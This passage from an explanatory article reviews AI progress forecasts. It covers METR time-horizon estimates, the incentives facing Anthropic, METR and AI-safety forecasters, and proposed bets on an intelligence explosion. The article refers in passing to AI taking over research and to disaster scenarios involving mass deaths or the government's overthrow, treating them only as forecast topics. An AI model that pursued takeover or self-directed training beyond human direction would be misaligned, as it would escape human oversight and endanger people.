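Greenblatt later explained one of his errors in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*. He had expected time horizons on large, easily checked programming tasks to be about four times as long as on METR's tasks, but they were about 20 times as long. On tasks picked at random from the work of AI companies, however, horizons were a half to a third as long as on METR's tasks. He had underestimated AI's progress on easily checked tasks, which doesn't show that it would do equally well on others.

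So the boldest forecasters have mostly expected advances somewhat too early, and some of the cautious ones have expected them too late. Ord predicted a slowdown from 2027 onwards, so nobody can grade that forecast yet. The forecasts graded so far all concern progress while people direct the research. Nobody has a track record of predicting what happens after AI takes over, because it has never happened, and forecasters who were right about coding agents may not be well prepared to predict it.

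### Who gains from each view

Anthropic gains if investors believe its models are improving at an extraordinary rate. Salvaggio points out that METR's report appeared shortly before Anthropic's stock market listing, in which the company was seeking a valuation of $1.4 trillion. He describes METR as independent but closely tied to the industry it monitors. Mother Jones adds that METR's access depends on Anthropic's cooperation, which gives METR a reason to avoid offending the company.

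But Anthropic's actions don't fit well with the idea that it wanted a bigger number for its investors. Rodriguez writes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that the company invited METR to check its public estimate, and that METR came back with a higher one. Anthropic had also promised to strengthen its security and monitoring by the time its models doubled the pace of research, so a higher figure brought obligations as well as publicity.

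The alarmed forecasters outside the companies are not very independent of one another. Mother Jones calls AI safety a small world and notes that two of its most prominent voices, METR's Ajeya Cotra and OpenAI board member Paul Christiano, are married. Speaking for himself, Christiano said in November that there was a "reasonable chance" of a disaster within six months that kills very large numbers of people, or of the government's overthrow. Mother Jones considers his view an outlier even in that community, where most people expect such extreme risks to be a few years away. Several of the November forecasts also responded to the same METR report, so they are not separate pieces of evidence.

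Sceptics have incentives too. A laboratory researcher told Field and colleagues that academics avoid the subject for fear of losing funding. Sceptics are probably also somewhat underrepresented among people who make detailed forecasts, because someone who thinks an intelligence explosion is absurd is unlikely to spend months modelling when one would happen.

### Bets

People lose money on a wrong bet, so betting can show how far they believe their own forecasts. AI Futures Project's *About Us* page invites anyone who disagrees with the group's forecasts to arrange a bet. The group also offers $100 for finding an error, at least $250 for changing its mind on an important forecast, and $2,500 for a high-quality alternative scenario.

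Agreeing on the terms of a bet about these outcomes can be hard. In a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, *75x more capable than the best human human at AI research*, a writer who had given about 60% odds to growth like that in the AI 2027 scenario offered a bet, and a critic attacked it. The critic said the writer must be very averse to risk, not believe the forecast, or be leaving out the fine print. The writer replied that an intelligence explosion might also take about a decade, which would be too late for many bets on the scenario's dates.

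Money may also be worth much less to the winner after an intelligence explosion. One solution is for the sceptic to pay first. For example, a sceptic could give a believer $1,000 now, and the believer would owe $2,500 at the end of 2028 if no frontier model had trained its successor by itself. Ignoring interest, someone who shared Clark's 60% estimate would break even on average, because a 40% chance of paying $2,500 costs $1,000. A sceptic who gave the event only a 20% chance would expect to get back $2,000. Both could reasonably accept, but they would still need a judge who could tell whether people had helped to train the model, and a company might keep that secret.
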